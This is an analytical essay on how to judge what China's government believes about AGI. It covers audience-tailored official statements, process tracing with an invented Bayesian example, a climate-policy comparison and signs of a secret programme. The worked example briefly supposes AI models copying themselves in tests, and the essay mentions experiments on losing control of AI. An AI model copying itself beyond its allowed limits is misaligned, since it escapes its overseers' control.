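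Chinese academic research became harder to access from abroad for a time. In March 2023 foreign universities learned that they would lose access to parts of CNKI, China's main academic database. Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study* connects the restrictions to an investigation by the Cyberspace Administration, which had accused CNKI of exposing major projects and key technological trends. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that some researchers got around the restrictions with software that gave them a Chinese internet address, or bought documents from sellers on the shopping site Taobao.

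California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) reports that the University of California began to regain access to CNKI in March 2024. The interruption can still distort comparisons over time. For example, the university temporarily lost a database of doctoral and master's theses. A scholar there might have found more Chinese theses on AGI in 2024 than in 2023 because access to the database had returned.

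### Speaking to foreigners

Officials also choose their words for their audience. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects hopeful Chinese statements about controlling AI. Its sources include a speech by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at the World Economic Forum in Davos and remarks by China's ambassador to the UN Security Council. Both were addressing foreigners whom China had reasons to reassure. MIRI also cites the third version of TC260's safety framework, which is better evidence of domestic policy because it is guidance for Chinese companies on what risks to look for.

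The believer in the ChinaTalk debate discounted Ding's words about competition as mere diplomacy. Anyone who does this should also discount the warnings of catastrophe that Chinese officials give abroad, because an analyst who discounts only one kind of statement will find what he or she expected.

Chinese think tanks advise the government, and MERICS notes that they also help it build "discourse power", meaning influence over what other countries discuss and on what terms. So a scholar who warns about AGI at a foreign workshop may be speaking sincerely, doing a job for the state, or both.

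One organization has different names for English and Chinese audiences. In February 2025 China launched what it calls its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development before safety and describes it as a research network. The English order may have been chosen for a foreign audience or just for a convenient abbreviation. Months after the launch, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found little public information about the organization.

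It is useful to check whether officials use the same words at home as they do abroad. The demand for human control of AI passes this check because Chinese officials made it at home before they made it abroad.

### What outside observers want to find

Foreign readers add their own biases. A translator with little time will choose *Qiushi*'s sentence about human survival over its pages on the United Nations, and most readers will then see only that sentence.

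People who want the United States to compete harder with China have a reason to conclude that the Chinese government believes in AGI, because that would support their requests for subsidies, export controls and lighter regulation. People worried about human extinction have a different reason to reach the same conclusion, since a treaty on superintelligence needs a Chinese government that takes superintelligence seriously. MIRI, for example, wants governments to halt or strictly regulate work on superintelligence.

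These groups overlap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the small circle behind the American chip controls of 2022. The circle included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Companies that want to sell chips to China have the opposite motive, since they benefit if Beijing seems uninterested in AGI.

Motives can make a claim hard to disprove, though they do not make it false. Hannas and colleagues looked for AGI research at Xiamen University, which another researcher had removed from a worldwide list of AGI programmes. They found papers that mentioned AGI, links with large technology companies and a visiting professorship for Ben Goertzel. They did not find an active programme, but decided this was probably "a distinction without a difference". A search does not test a claim if finding a programme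 and not finding one lead to the same conclusion.

Hannas and colleagues also wanted careful monitoring to prevent overreaction. They recalled the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles. They had an interest in the matter, because they were proposing a permanent team of about ten people to do the monitoring.

### How process tracing works

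Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines the method as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence". A researcher divides a supposed cause into steps and asks what trace each step should have left. For a Western idea about AGI, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Trace it should leave | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese expert reads the foreign work | Translations, citations, talks | Often |
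| The expert recommends the idea to leaders | An internal report and a leader's comments | Rarely |
| Drafters put the idea into a policy | Earlier drafts, minutes, ministries' objections | Rarely |
| Leaders approve the policy | The final wording | Usually |
| Officials carry it out | Rules, contracts, grants, buildings | Partly |

The evidence is therefore best at the beginning and the end of the chain. In an essay for CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, Sheehan started with China's finished rules on algorithms, divided them into terms, concepts and requirements, and traced each one back through the bureaucracy, Chinese debates and foreign discussion. This works well for a detailed regulation, but there is much less to trace in a half-sentence about general AI in a five-year plan.

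In a hoop test, researchers check a condition that must hold if a claim is true. If a foreign report shaped a Chinese plan, the drafters must have been able to learn its contents before they finished. The White House reports of October 2016 could not have started China's AI planning, which had already begun, but they could have influenced later drafts. Passing the test is only weak evidence of influence, because the drafters could also have known about thousands of other documents.

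Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. Collier takes an example from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone puts opium in a stable boy's dinner of curried mutton. The curry hid the taste, so the plot must have begun with someone in the household where the meal was prepared. A Chinese example is the set of four ways of choosing a machine's motives that Liu and colleagues took from Bostrom. A smoking gun strongly supports a claim, but its absence does not refute the claim, since most borrowers leave no such clue.

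Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think these named tests are unnecessary. Evidence ranges from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive, and dividing it into types hides how much its strength varies. They prefer to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation and combine the estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

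### A worked example

Suppose an American company publishes a report on the danger of AI that copies itself, and four months later a Chinese standards committee warns about the same danger. Did the report influence the warning? The case and all the numbers below are invented.

The calculation starts with even odds between two explanations. Either the American report shaped the Chinese text, or the committee wrote it for domestic reasons and would have written the same thing without the report. Each piece of evidence then gets a probability under each explanation.

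| Evidence | If the report shaped the text | If the causes were domestic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese text came out within six months of the report | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| It uses several of the same unusual terms | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| An adviser tells an interviewer that the drafters used the report | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |

The last row covers only what the adviser said, whether or not it was true. Fairfield and Charman recommend this because people forget, boast and protect themselves. An adviser might invent a foreign source to seem well read, or deny a real one to seem patriotic.

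Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

1 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 36

The odds are now 36 to 1 that the report shaped the text, a probability of about 97%.

But the three pieces of evidence may not be independent. Suppose the adviser joined the committee after it had finished, noticed the similar terms and concluded that the drafters must have used the American report. The adviser would then have said the same thing under either explanation, so the testimony adds nothing to the evidence from the wording. Its ratio is 1 instead of 3, which lowers the odds to 12 to 1 and the probability to 92%. Similarly, five news articles that all rely on one translator's remark add nothing to the remark itself.

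A third explanation, a common cause, weakens the case for American influence more. Perhaps engineers in both countries had seen new AI models copy themselves in tests, and each group wrote about what it had seen. The timing would then be as likely as under American influence, 0.8. Similar terms would also be fairly likely, say 0.3, because engineers tend to describe the same behaviour in the same technical language.

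Fairfield and Charman advise starting again when a new explanation turns up. If all three begin with an equal chance, the comparison without the adviser is:

- American influence: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- domestic causes: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- the technology itself: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

American influence now has a probability of 0.48 ÷ 0.76, or about 63%. Part of the drop comes from starting at one third instead of one half. If American influence starts at one half and the other two explanations share the rest, the result is 77%. In both cases, including a common cause makes American influence likely rather than nearly certain.

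A copied mistake could restore the confidence. If the American report contained a mistake, such as a wrong date for an experiment, drafters who used the report might repeat it one time in five, while drafters who did not use it might make the same mistake one time in 500. Finding the mistake in the Chinese text would raise the probability from 63% to 99%. Not finding it would lower the probability only to 58%.

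Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary. They would call evidence decisive only at around 1,000 to 1, far above the 36 to 1 in the first calculation. The main benefit of using them is that two analysts can see where they disagree. One may think the shared terms are distinctive, while the other thinks any engineer would use them. They can then count how often the terms appear elsewhere.

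### The climate comparison

The worked example treats foreign and domestic causes as competing explanations, but *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes a case in which a foreign idea became a domestic aim.

China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on its emissions. Its industry was growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. Some Chinese commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), a Western plot to slow China's development. Foreign appeals achieved little while most officials saw climate change as a problem for rich countries.

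Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China. Their 2006 report found that worsening droughts and other effects already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a central part of its five-year plan, and public denial of climate change faded, possibly in part because of censorship.

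China accepted that climate change was dangerous but did not accept the foreign remedy. In 2007, a year after the report, President Hu Jintao still insisted that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. The AI debate followed a similar pattern in autumn 2026, when *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival while the foreign ministry rejected an American call to slow down.

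Chan argues that China's leaders sincerely believe in the danger of climate change. He reasons that if they cared only about energy security, they would not work so hard to move away from coal, which China has plenty of. This argument is good but not conclusive, because burning less coal also reduces smog, and clean technology became a large export industry. Eco-Business' *How climate became China's strategy for survival and security* explains the change mainly by China's fear of being cut off from essential technology, fuel and food.

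These explanations can all be partly true. The idea of dangerous climate change came largely from international science, Chinese researchers gave officials a national reason to act on it, and energy security and exports gave them reasons to continue. In such a case, it is better to ask separately where the idea came from, why officials adopted it and why they keep funding it than to ask whether it is foreign or domestic.

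Process tracing can allow for overlapping causes. Fairfield and Charman suggest replacing two such causes with a scale of explanations, which here would run from mainly foreign, through an equal mixture, to mainly domestic. "Mainly" is hard to define, but one workable definition is that a cause was the main one if the policy would have come much later, or in a very different form, without it.

The comparison with AI is limited because Chinese scientists could measure droughts in China, whereas much of the evidence about losing control of AI comes from experiments and accidents at American companies. Climate policy also had time to develop, as 18 years passed between the founding of the UN panel and the Chinese report. Still, Chan usefully points out that China's leaders could take large-scale AI risks seriously without expecting AGI soon. A Chinese government study of how runaway AI might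 damage Chinese power grids or banks would therefore be better evidence of real concern than another speech about risks to humanity.

### What a hidden programme would reveal

People who believe China has a secret AGI programme can answer any objection by saying that the programme is secret. This reply has some merit. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for education researchers, distinguishes evidence that contradicts an explanation from evidence that is unavailable. Unavailable evidence limits how confident both believers and sceptics can be.

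Finding no evidence of a secret is informative when outsiders would expect to see some. Suppose an analyst initially gives a hidden programme a 20% chance of existing, then finds no clear sign of it. If such a programme would have left a visible sign 70% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. If it would have left one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. A Politburo conversation about AGI is like the 10% case, because the leaders could easily keep it private. A programme large enough to compete with the leading American companies is probably like the 70% case, because it would need things that are hard to hide.

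Electricity is the hardest of these to conceal. A cluster of 100,000 advanced AI chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. A million chips would need about 1,500 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Chinese chips generally use more power for the same work, so a cluster built with them would be even easier to notice. Satellites can photograph the substations, power lines and cooling equipment, but the photographs don't show what the building is for.

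China had a limited supply of the best chips in 2026, so a secret project that took several hundred thousand would leave fewer for companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Outsiders might notice unexplained shortages, unusual orders for memory chips or more smuggling.

Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. Hannas and colleagues list the disappearance of important researchers, or of whole lines of research, as a sign to watch for, along with new buildings, larger budgets, suspicious purchases and concentrations of computing power. Most of these signs would also accompany an ordinary boom in commercial AI, so any one of them alone is weak evidence.

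Spending is easier to hide than electricity use or staff. The state could put a project's cost in the military budget or spread it among provinces and state companies. But local governments usually need land, loans and contractors for large projects, and each can leave a record.

Observers can also overlook public information, as Hannas and colleagues admit they did with the growth of AI research in Wuhan. In records from 2018 and 2019, they found that China's main science foundation awarded grants for AI and brain research that averaged less than $120,000. They dismissed two grants to scientists in Wuhan, worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, as oddities. They also missed the opening of a large computing centre there in May 2021.

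The Wuhan case also shows how hindsight can mislead. The two large grants paid for brain mapping, which has obvious medical uses. They looked like part of an AGI effort only after the analysts had decided that Wuhan was a centre of AGI research.

The hardest programme to detect would be one inside an ordinary company, where the chips, power and staff were visible and only the purpose was secret. ChinaTalk suggested that a sudden concentration of resources, together with a change in public tone, would signal a new policy, but a government hiding such a programme would not change its tone. Outsiders would have to watch how the company behaved. If DeepSeek stopped releasing its models and publishing its methods, or if officials ordered Alibaba to take processors away from paying customers, that would be better evidence of a secret programme than another large data centre.
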